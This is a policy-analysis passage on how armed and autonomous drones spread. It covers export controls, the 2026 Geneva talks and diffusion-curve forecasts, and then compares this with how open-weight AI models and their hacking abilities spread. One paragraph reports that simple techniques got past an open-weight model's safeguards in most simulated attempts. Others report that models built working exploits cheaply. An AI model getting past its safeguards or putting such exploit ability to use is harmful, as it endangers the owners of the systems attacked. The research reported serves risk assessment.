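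Conditions on the buyer may work better than thresholds. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments should obtain assurances, for goods that could contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, that the recipient will not modify them or pass them on without consent. An exporter could require a similar promise not to add target selection to a munition. This promise would be hard to enforce because software updates leave no visible trace. It would also fail if the seller supplied the update, unless the seller's government licensed updates separately.

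### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Diplomats have tried to deal with autonomous weapons directly through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish negotiating within a year. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

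Russia and the United States opposed the proposal. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and raised procedural objections, while the United States preferred voluntary standards. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with the news reports.

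He describes how the text weakened during the final night. Delegates replaced a "protocol" with an "instrument" that would contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still called for negotiations on an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected that phrase and the word "negotiate", and by half past three both were gone. The group of experts now had a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only at the end of that work whether the instrument should be binding, so any one of them can still block a treaty.

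Swiss officials, who chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on such rules, according to ABC News. Campaigners now have to decide whether to wait until 2028 or seek a treaty elsewhere, where Russia and the United States could not veto it but would not have to join.

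These talks concern the use of autonomous weapons more than their sale. None of the disputed wording that Løvold describes covers exports, and a mandate to elaborate an instrument does not change any exporter's licensing rules in the meantime. A later text could cover sales, as the convention's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons does by banning their transfer as well as their use. Binding limits on use would also affect some sales indirectly, through the risk assessments that the Arms Trade Treaty requires, but of the five main drone exporters, only China has joined that treaty.

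## How fast autonomous functions are likely to spread to more states

Nobody publishes a list of the states that have autonomous weapons. The nearest guide is the record of which states have armed drones, which outside observers have kept for more than a decade. A forecast for autonomy can start by checking how well simple methods would have predicted the spread of armed drones, then adjust for the ways software spreads differently from aircraft.

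### What the forecast counts

A single forecast for "autonomous drones" would mix three very different numbers:

- Terminal guidance: states whose forces have drones or loitering munitions with this function.
- Autonomous target selection: states whose forces have drones or loitering munitions with this function, whether or not they use it.
- Use without approval: states whose forces have let such a weapon attack in combat without a person approving each target.

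All three leave out ordinary missiles, mines and the automatic guns that defend ships. For decades, many armies have had missiles that home in on a marked tank, so including them would put nearly every army in the terminal-guidance count.

The count for target selection depends most on definitions. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) calls defining an autonomous weapon "yet more fraught" than defining an armed drone, and defines autonomous weapons as those that require machine-based decision-making, which it equates with AI. The Harpy needs nothing that most people would call AI, so it might not meet that definition. The count here includes it, and the states that own it make up a large part of the starting figure.

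### The logistic and Bass curves

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, and the simplest such curve is the logistic:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

N(t) is the number of states that own the weapon in year t, and K is the number that will ever own it. The growth rate r is roughly the yearly percentage growth while there are still few owners, so r = 0.2 means about 20% a year. The midpoint m is the year when half of the eventual owners have the weapon and growth is fastest. The constant e is about 2.718.

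The same curve gives the number of new owners per year, which is r × N × (1 − N/K). With 54 owners, a ceiling of 87 and a growth rate of 0.29, that comes to about six a year. With a ceiling of 60, the number falls to between two and three, even at a growth rate of 0.49, because few potential buyers remain.

In the logistic curve, all growth comes from existing owners, so it cannot start from zero. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a more general model in 1969 to forecast sales of household appliances:

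New owners per year = (p + q × N/K) × (K − N)

Here K − N is the number of states that may still buy. Each year a share p of them buys regardless of what other states do, for instance because a seller makes a good offer. The coefficient q measures how strongly existing owners lead others to buy, through rivalry or example. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve with r equal to q.

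The drone record shows both imitation and buying that doesn't depend on how many states already own the weapon. The surge of interest in loitering munitions after Azerbaijan's victory in 2020 looks like imitation, which q measures. China's arrival as a seller mostly raised p, the rate of independent buying. Suppose p is 0.02, q is 0.3 and the ceiling is 87 owners. The model then gives 1.7 new owners in the first year, but only three states had armed drones by the end of 2010. Starting from those three, it gives 2.5 new owners a year, while the actual average from 2011 to 2019 was 1.7. Before China began selling, p must have been much lower because governments had no such offers to accept.

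Horowitz and colleagues call China's entry into the drone export market a supply shock and argue that such shocks can change how a weapon spreads over time. Turkey's exports were probably another supply shock. A curve fitted to earlier data would not have predicted either shock.

### Testing the curves on armed drones

Three states acquired armed drones from 2001 to the end of 2010, about one every three years. Eighteen states had them in 2019 and 54 in 2026. A forecast made at the end of 2010 by extending the earlier rate would have predicted six and eight.

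A forecaster at the end of 2019 would have had better data. The number of owners had grown from 3 to 18 in nine years, or 22% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 71 owners by November 2026, 17 more than the actual number. The forecast would have stayed close until purchases slowed. It gave 40 owners for the end of 2023, when there were 43, and 51 for March 2025, when there were 48.

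The forecast also depends on the starting count of owners, which may have been 21 instead of 18. A passage quoted in ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones* suggests that the higher figure leaves out China, in which case the count would be 22. Starting from 21 or 22, the same method gives 93 or 101 owners for November 2026. An error of three or four states in the 2019 count would thus have changed the forecast by 20 to 30 states.

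Adding a ceiling on the number of owners lowers the forecast. Logistic curves through the 2010 and 2019 figures (3 and 18) give 41 owners in November 2026 with a ceiling of 60, 50 with a ceiling of 102, and 58 with a ceiling of 193. A ceiling of about 137 would have given the correct number, but on that curve growth would still have been speeding up in 2026, when it had in fact slowed.

The next table uses more recent data. Each curve passes through 20 owners at the start of 2021 and 54 in November 2026, so only the ceiling differs. The ceiling of 87 is the number of countries that flew midsize drones in 2015, according to the CNAS study *A World of Proliferated Drones* (Sayler 2015). The ceiling of 102 is Gettinger's 2020 count of countries with active military drone inventories.

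| Ceiling (K) | What it stands for | Growth rate (r) | End of 2023 (actual: 43) | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Slightly more than today's owners | 0.49 | 41 | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| 70 | Today's owners, states close to buying and a few more | 0.36 | 38 | 61 | 66 | 69 |
| 87 | Countries with midsize drones in 2015 | 0.29 | 36 | 65 | 73 | 83 |
| 102 | Countries with military drones in 2020 | 0.26 | 35 | 67 | 78 | 94 |
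| 193 | All UN members | 0.21 | 34 | 72 | 92 | 138 |

The choice of ceiling changes the projection by 14 owners in 2028 and by 78 in 2035. Without a ceiling, the same two points would give about 250 owners in 2035, more than the number of states in the world.

The curve with the lowest ceiling, 60 owners, comes closest to the actual figure for 2023. Recent growth also suggests a low ceiling. The total has grown by about 3.6 owners a year since March 2025, which is between the current rates implied by ceilings of 60 (2.6 a year) and 70 (4.5 a year) and well below the rate implied by a ceiling of 87 (5.9 a year). But a ceiling of 60 is probably too low, because Drone Wars UK lists eight more states as close to operating armed drones, and the total will reach 62 if all eight succeed. A range of 65 to 80 owners in 2035 seems reasonable, unless another seller changes the market as China and Turkey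 did.

### What earlier forecasters got wrong

Forecasters who didn't use curves sometimes overestimated the spread and sometimes underestimated it. *Armed and Dangerous?*, a 2014 RAND Corporation report by Davis, McNerney and colleagues, identified 23 countries that might be developing armed drones, including eight that might be developing large ones. The team expected only a few rich, technologically advanced countries to be able to develop long-range systems, and thought others would probably find weapons such as crewed aircraft more cost-effective.

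The RAND team was right about development. Of the eight countries that were developing large drones, China, Iran, Russia, Turkey and the United States came to own drones they had built themselves, while India, Taiwan and the UAE did not. But the team had seen few confirmed sales of complete armed drones and gave much less attention to buyers than to makers. Today 48 of the 54 owners imported their first armed drones. RAND's researchers had changed their assessment by 2018, when a study ordered by Congress found that the spread of large drones was "accelerating", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*.

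In *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation*, Zenko and Kreps (2014) thought that most states could not match the intelligence, satellite links and engineering behind American strikes, but could afford to buy drones from the United States or Israel. They named Pakistan, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the UAE as states with the money and desire to acquire armed drones. All four had them within two years, and none got them from the United States or Israel. Zenko and Kreps knew of reported Chinese sales, but underestimated how quickly China would become the main supplier.

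Zenko and Kreps also gave an example of a forecast that was too high. President Kennedy predicted 15 to 20 nuclear-armed states by 1975, but they counted only nine that have ever acquired the weapons, although 45 could build them. They took this as evidence that international norms can limit the spread of a weapon that many states could make.

*Every Country Will Have Armed Drones Within 10 Years* (Tucker, 2014) collected predictions that overshot in the same way. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, expected armed drones to be everywhere "really quickly" once China began exporting them, and in every country within a decade. By the end of that decade, about a quarter of states had them. Sharkey was right about China's importance, but many states that could have bought armed drones did not. Some had no enemy to use them against, and others had little money or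 better uses for it. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor and former Navy fighter pilot, was more careful. She agreed that most countries could have armed drones within ten years, but thought it premature to say that they would.

In a 2015 study, Sayler counted ten states that owned armed drones and another 20 with armed drone programmes. She expected more owners within five to ten years but gave no number, and judged large military drones unaffordable for many armed forces. Turkey's cheaper TB2 reduced that obstacle. The study also included an early sign of the spread, as the armed share of drones transferred between states rose from zero in 1985–2004 to 1.5% in 2005–09 and 2.6% in 2010–14.

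The best predictions came from counting states that were about to receive drones. In May 2018 Drone Wars UK counted 12 states that had deployed armed drones and nine that were very close to having them, which suggested a total of 21 in the next few years. There were 20 at the start of 2021. Around the end of 2023 the group counted 43 owners and expected another dozen in the near future, for a total of about 55. There were 54 in November 2026. The totals could match even if some expected buyers dropped out and others took their place, but orders seem to be a good guide for about three years ahead.

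Forecasters can't use this method for autonomy. Aircraft orders usually become public eventually, but an order for software that selects targets may never be announced, and satellites can't photograph its delivery.

Forecasts specifically about autonomy also have a mixed record. Davis and colleagues at RAND thought that only a wealthy, technologically advanced military power could manufacture small drones that loiter over enemy territory and recognise their own targets. In 2017 CNAS wrote that basic drones had already spread too widely to stop, but that the United States could still slow the spread of "advanced autonomy". Since then Russia has probably fielded the V2U, which relies on commercial technology. Russia is an advanced military power, so the RAND prediction has not strictly failed, but the technology was far cheaper than either group seems to have expected. Sharkey warned in 2014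 that fully autonomous drones would spread as quickly as armed ones. It is too early to say whether they will.

### Reasons to expect faster spread

States that already own a weapon can gain autonomous functions through an update. Suppose a maker has sold a camera-guided munition to 12 countries and then offers all of them an update that adds target selection. The number of states with that function could rise by 12 within months, without any new deliveries of the weapon. The logistic curve and the Bass model don't allow for such a jump, because both assume that each state makes its own purchase.

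Price is less of a barrier to terminal guidance than it was to armed drones. A module with terminal guidance costs about $50 in Ukraine, while a single TB2 costs about $5 million, so almost any army could afford a few thousand modules. A lack of training, drones or access to a seller may still exclude some states.

There are also more sellers. China and later Turkey supplied most new owners of armed drones, and companies in Israel, Turkey, Ukraine, Sweden, the UAE and elsewhere already offer guidance or recognition software. Demand for the aircraft that carry such software is growing too. SIPRI reports that producers are making and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before, because of current wars and states' desire to refill or expand their stocks.

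Autonomy can also make weapons easier to use. Peter Singer of the Brookings Institution told Tucker that flying a Predator once required a pilot, and that the drones on sale would become more autonomous and easier to operate. Shorter training removes one obstacle that delayed first-time owners of large drones.

Political restraint has also weakened. More than 60 countries endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain, signed its successor, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. China, Israel and the United States, three of the five main drone exporters, did not sign. The declaration would not have bound them, so its weak support matters mainly as a sign that exporters expect little pressure to hold back.

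### Reasons to expect slower spread

Testing is harder for target selection than for terminal guidance. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's error rate is below 1%, an army needs about 300 independent tests without a mistake, because the upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. That would use up $135,000 worth of $450 drones, or $15 million worth of $50,000 munitions. Replaying recorded video is cheaper, but the results hold only for the conditions tested. Snow, forest and a crowded town each need their own tests, and many buyers have no test range or specialists to run them.

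Commanders may also refuse to rely on a function that works, as the requests for safeguards on DoDAAM's gun turret suggest, especially if their radio link is good enough to keep a person in control.

Decoys and new camouflage could reduce the value of autonomy before many states have it. If fibre-optic cable stays cheap and effective against jamming, buyers will also have less reason to pay for autonomous target selection.

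Autonomous target selection also attracts different customers from armed drones, and this may matter most. Many of the states that bought their first armed drones after 2020 were fighting insurgents, who seldom have strong jammers and often look like civilians. Software that recognises tanks is of little use against such fighters. Demand for autonomous target selection comes mainly from states that expect to fight a well-equipped army, and there are fewer of those. The number of states that eventually adopt it could therefore stay below the number that own armed drones, even though the software is much cheaper than the aircraft.

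### How long earlier weapons took to reach ten and 25 owners

The table compares how long armed drones and loitering munitions took to reach their tenth and twenty-fifth owners. Sayler counted ten armed drone owners in mid-2015, and the number reached twenty-five around the end of 2021, according to Drone Wars UK's counts. The last column applies each lag to camera-guided munitions that select their own targets, starting from 2020, the year of the alleged Kargu-2 attacks in Libya.

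| Precedent | Tenth owner | Twenty-fifth owner | Implied dates for camera-guided target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drones, from the first owner in 2001 | 14 years | About 20 years | 2034 and 2040 |
| Armed drones, from the first export in 2007 | 8 years | About 14 years | 2028 and 2034 |
| Loitering munitions, from the first Harpy test in 1989 | Probably 20–30 years | Probably more than 30 years | 2040–2050 and after 2050 |

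The figures for loitering munitions are rough because no public list shows when each state got its first one. Only five states are known to have had the Harpy, and some of Israel's later sales of loitering munitions probably went to repeat customers. The twenty-fifth state to own them therefore probably got its first after the 2020 war.

The starting year is also uncertain. STM first showed the Kargu selecting targets in a public test in July 2025, and counting from then would make every date five years later. The loitering munition precedent probably implies too slow a spread, because Israel was the main seller for most of that time and few states faced the kind of air defences that the Harpy attacks. The armed drone precedents may also imply too slow a spread, because every new owner had to obtain aircraft, ground stations and trained crews.

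### Estimates for 2028, 2030 and 2035

The estimates below are this report's own. They come from logistic curves, with a low, central and high version for each quantity.

| Quantity | States in late 2026 | Ceiling (K) | Growth rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | 30 / 40 / 50 | 100 / 130 / 150 | 0.20 / 0.25 / 0.30 |
| Autonomous target selection | 8 / 11 / 15 | 50 / 70 / 100 | 0.15 / 0.25 / 0.30 |

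Nobody has counted the states that hold drones or loitering munitions with terminal guidance. The starting figure of 30 to 50 is a guess based on the number of sellers and known transfers. The lowest ceiling is about the number of countries that had military drones in 2020, and the others are higher because small guided drones are cheap. The growth rates of 0.20 to 0.30 match those of the armed drone curves with ceilings of 87 or more.

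For target selection, the starting figure includes Israel and the four known buyers of the Harpy. Russia probably belongs on the list because of the V2U. The rest of the range covers Ukraine, buyers of the Kargu and states with their own programmes, because outsiders do not know which of them have a working function. The low growth rate is lower than in any armed drone curve in the earlier table, to allow for the difficulty of testing and for buyers' reluctance. The ceilings range from slightly below the number of states that own armed drones today to about the number that had any military drones in 2020.

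There is too little history of use without human approval to fit a separate curve, so the estimates draw on the record of armed drones. About 22 of the 54 owners of armed drones, or 41%, seem to have carried out strikes with their own forces. The high estimate takes 40% of the high figure for target selection. The central and low estimates use 25% and 20%, because owners can fire most weapons that select targets with a person choosing each target instead, and many will prefer to.

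| States that | Late 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold weapons with terminal guidance | 30–50 (40) | 40–70 (55) | 50–95 (70) | 70–130 (105) |
| Hold weapons capable of autonomous target selection | 8–15 (11) | 10–25 (17) | 15–35 (24) | 20–70 (45) |
| Have used such weapons without approval of each target | 1–4 (2) | 2–10 (4) | 3–15 (6) | 4–30 (11) |

The central estimate is in brackets. Each range should have about an 80% chance of containing the true number, but that is a judgement. The late 2026 figures are also estimates, and an error in them would carry through to every later column. The 2035 ranges are wide because the ceilings are uncertain, as they were for armed drones.

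On the central curve, the twenty-fifth state gets weapons capable of autonomous target selection in 2031, compared with 2029 on the high curve and 2038 on the low curve. The central date is three years earlier than the faster armed drone precedent implies. Part of the difference comes from counting the states that own the Harpy, which the precedent leaves out, and part from assuming that modules and updates save time.

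The estimates for use rest on the weakest evidence. Russia has probably let V2U munitions choose targets. The strongest reading of the UN panel's account of Libya would add at least one more state, and Ukraine may have used the function without saying so. How fast use spreads will depend on which states go to war, and that can change quickly. The number of states with publicly confirmed use will be lower than the estimates and could still be only one or two in 2030.

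### What would change the estimates

The clearest evidence for raising the estimates for target selection would be a seller offering it as a standard feature and naming several buyers. If an exporter sent its existing customers an update that added target selection, the high curve would become the better forecast for 2030. Failed demonstrations, or buyers paying to have the function removed, would favour the low curve.

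Ukraine's export permits are the most useful indicator of how fast terminal guidance will spread. If Ukraine's fast permit procedure starts to work and module makers sell to dozens of countries, the number of states with terminal guidance could pass 70 by the end of 2028. If fibre-optic cable replaces guidance software in most units outside Ukraine as well, the number could stay below 50.

Use will be harder to observe. The estimates for use should be raised if munitions recovered from a war other than Ukraine's have no radio link, carry recognition software, and are shown to have left their planned route to attack. A serious accident, such as an autonomous weapon killing many of its own side's soldiers, could slow adoption by cautious armies for years, but it would have less effect on governments that tolerate unreliable weapons.

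A treaty could lower all the long-range estimates for target selection and use, but not by much before 2030. The expert group in Geneva has until 2028 to work on an instrument, and states would then need time to ratify it. A ban on transfers that China, Israel, Turkey and the United States all accepted would be strong evidence for a ceiling nearer 50 states than 100. The history of armed drone sales suggests that if any of the four stayed out, buyers would turn to that seller.

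New counts of armed drone owners will also help test the method. About three new owners a year until 2028 would support a ceiling of 60 to 70 owners. Six or more a year would suggest a ceiling near 87 or above, in which case the slowdown since 2023 was probably only a pause and the ceilings assumed for autonomous functions may also be too low.

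## What the drone record implies for forecasting the spread of other dual-use AI

The trade in armed drones suggests some rules of thumb for forecasting the spread of other dual-use AI. Buyers refused by one seller look for another, so the number of willing sellers predicts spread better than the leading exporter's policy. Many buyers never use their drones. Controls on physical features like payload do not cover functions like target selection. These rules apply fairly well to AI models, but the timing differs. Anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost, while training and running the strongest models takes large numbers of scarce chips.

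Only open-weight models spread by copying. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own computers and run the model for customers, so they can refuse some requests, ban users or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these options permanently. Most of the evidence concerns hacking, the best-measured harmful capability, which defenders also use to find and fix flaws.

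### What a refusal delays

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build complete, sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system). Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could also build complete exploits, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

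By that account, others could get something similar about four months after Anthropic's restriction began. The first Chinese deliveries of armed drones came one to two years after American refusals to sell them.

Several groups estimate how far open-weight models usually lag behind closed ones by finding when the best closed models first matched a given open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, and Barry uses the hacking version of that index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each run their own tests. AISI reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Raschka (2026)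 counts the lag in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Source | Published | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Summer 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
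| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

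It is also unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a gap of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026, while Epoch's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Most of the results fall between four and eight months.

### Which sellers count

Z.ai had commercial reasons to publish. According to CAISI, it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. At least three other developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China and Amazon in the United States, published strong models in 2026. Any one of them can undo a closed developer's restriction, much as Turkey alone could supply drones to states that the United States and China did not supply.

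Counting willing sellers therefore works for forecasting the spread of AI too, and government policy aimed only at the leading suppliers again misses the others. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

AI followers depend on the leaders in a way that Baykar never depended on American drone makers. Many use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. An early distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the computing power used to train the original. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking the practice. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to release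 its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, which a person familiar with the matter partly blamed on the new safeguards. A leading AI company can thus slow its followers without any change in the law, whereas a drone maker could hardly slow its rivals by refusing a sale.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Even without distillation, followers would catch up with any given model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the reason as a simple formula:

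p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips provide more computing operations per dollar, and better training methods need fewer operations to reach the same performance, so the investment needed to train a model to a given performance falls every year. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. In their example, the cost of training software to classify images with 93% accuracy went from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, falling by a factor of nearly four each year.

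The same improvements let the biggest investor get better performance for its money. This performance effect explains how a leader can stay ahead while its old capabilities spread. The effect weakens when performance on a task has a ceiling, because the leader gains little from further investment and the others catch up. Performance at recognising a tank on an open road may already be near its ceiling, which would help explain how a cheap module can do it.

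Newer estimates of the yearly fall in training compute differ widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year.
- Epoch AI derives about sixfold from its capabilities index.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.
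- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the model that reached each level with the least compute, which is closest to a follower's situation.

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks go out of date within a few years, so each estimate is based on only a few models. The gains also come partly from better data and may be larger for bigger training runs, in which case small developers benefit less than average.

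A rough formula connects these figures with the lag. Suppose a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, the requirement for a fixed capability falls by a factor of c each year, and the follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year. It then matches the leader's current model after

ln k / ln(c × g) years

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and grows at that rate, while the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it reaches the leader's current capability in about eight months. If its compute stops growing, it needs 15 months. These estimates assume that the follower learns new training methods as soon as the leader does, which has become less likely because leading companies now publish less. Distillation, which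 trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps the follower catch up.

Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. The price per unit of text has fallen more slowly, about 60-fold between 2020 and 2026, or twofold a year, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), but the 2026 model in that comparison is also far more capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards performed as well as the best models had a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). Controls on large data centres cannot stop people from using a model that runs on a home computer.

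### Chips as the scarce part

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some Chinese companies have used them by renting computing time in data centres abroad. Others may have acquired Nvidia processors without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the first route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants it to stop companies from using remote computing to get around controls on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or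 other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue without risking future export restrictions. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. One of them said the rule could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027. Both forecasts come from unnamed people who spoke when the rule was a week old. Z.ai has also adapted. In late November it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

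If the reports are right, the chip rule has held back Chinese developers more than American refusals held back drone buyers, because the developers lack another seller. Saudi Arabia could get an armed drone from Chengdu or Istanbul, while Moonshot's reported delays suggest it cannot buy enough equivalent chips elsewhere. The rule of thumb about refused buyers depends on another seller being available for drones too, since Turkey struggled to replace its Canadian cameras.

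### Thresholds that lose their force

The chip rule sets its threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance" across linked data centres. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. If each H100 managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them would need about ten years for a run of that size. If the computation needed for the same capability keeps falling sixfold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under four months by the end of 2028.

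*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must keep lowering compute thresholds in general, and that training will eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor. The MTCR's 500 kg payload threshold never had this problem, because a bomb of a given weight is as hard to lift as it was in 1987. Its weakness was that small drones turned out to be useful weapons. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because small specialised models may also be dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and whose successors might help design biological weapons, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of the general-purpose GPT-3.

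The November rule also formally removed a licensing category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American controls therefore apply more to chips than to finished models. That is reasonable for weights anyone can already download, but it leaves the main decision about releasing closed models to the companies.

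### Having a model and using it

Outsiders can estimate what fraction of armed drone owners have carried out strikes, but they cannot make a similar estimate for open-weight models. Nobody knows who has downloaded one, so outsiders can count only the known uses.

In September 2026, the security specialist Sanabria (2026) reported in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI to write deceptive emails, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks. He had seen little evidence that they routinely used it to create exploits for unknown flaws. Most criminals didn't need new flaws because they still made enough money from old, unrepaired ones. Drone owners with no war to fight similarly have little need to use their weapons.

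The cyber risks of AI may have begun to materialise in October, when a wave of critical software flaws became public. Lambert (2026) dates the change to that month in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but he cautions against treating cryptocurrency thefts as a new harm to society, because hackers have robbed that industry for years. He does not establish how much of the harm came from open-weight models.

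AI models that can hack are easier to use than drones, because the model supplies much of the skill. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 of compute. AISI's simulated company network would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and a full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. GLM-5.2 did not get all the way through, and the network had no defenders responding. An attacker must also choose a worthwhile target, avoid retaliation and turn access into money or military effect. A forecast of harm should therefore allow for a gap between release and use, though probably a shorter one than the years that some drone buyers needed.

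### Nuclear weapons, the opposite case

Nuclear weapons have not reached dozens of states, though a forecaster who knew only the drone record might expect every dangerous technology to do so. President Kennedy predicted 15 to 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but that year there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device in 1974. Nine states have the weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

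| | Nuclear weapons | Armed drones | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a new owner | Billions of dollars | About $5 million per TB2, and more with support | Free to download; modest to run |
| Visibility | Large plants; tests that instruments detect | Aircraft that satellites can photograph | Almost none |
| Alliances | American protection reduced demand | American partners bought from China and Turkey | Little effect |
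| Treaty | Nearly universal, with inspections | None; the MTCR is voluntary | None |
| Sellers | None for complete weapons | Several | At least four strong developers |

Cost alone does not explain why so few states have nuclear weapons, because most states able to build them never did. Many had less reason to do so while an ally protected them. The United States used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on its protection to make them abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. It had less leverage over drone buyers, who lost little by buying from China instead.

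The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave inspectors access to civilian nuclear sites in nearly every country, and governments that supplied nuclear equipment tightened their rules after India's nuclear test. In the 1970s France agreed to sell plutonium separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan, then dropped both sales under American pressure. Some refused buyers found another seller in a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, which supplied enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Only North Korea went on to build a bomb, and its first ones used plutonium it had produced itself. Buyers of nuclear equipment and drawings still faced years of difficult work, whereas buyers of a Turkish drone received a finished weapon, and people who download an AI model also receive a finished product.

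Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he gave his forecast as a warning of how many states he expected to have nuclear weapons if efforts to limit them failed. The low number that followed is partly evidence that those efforts worked, so AI forecasters should also state which policies they assume.

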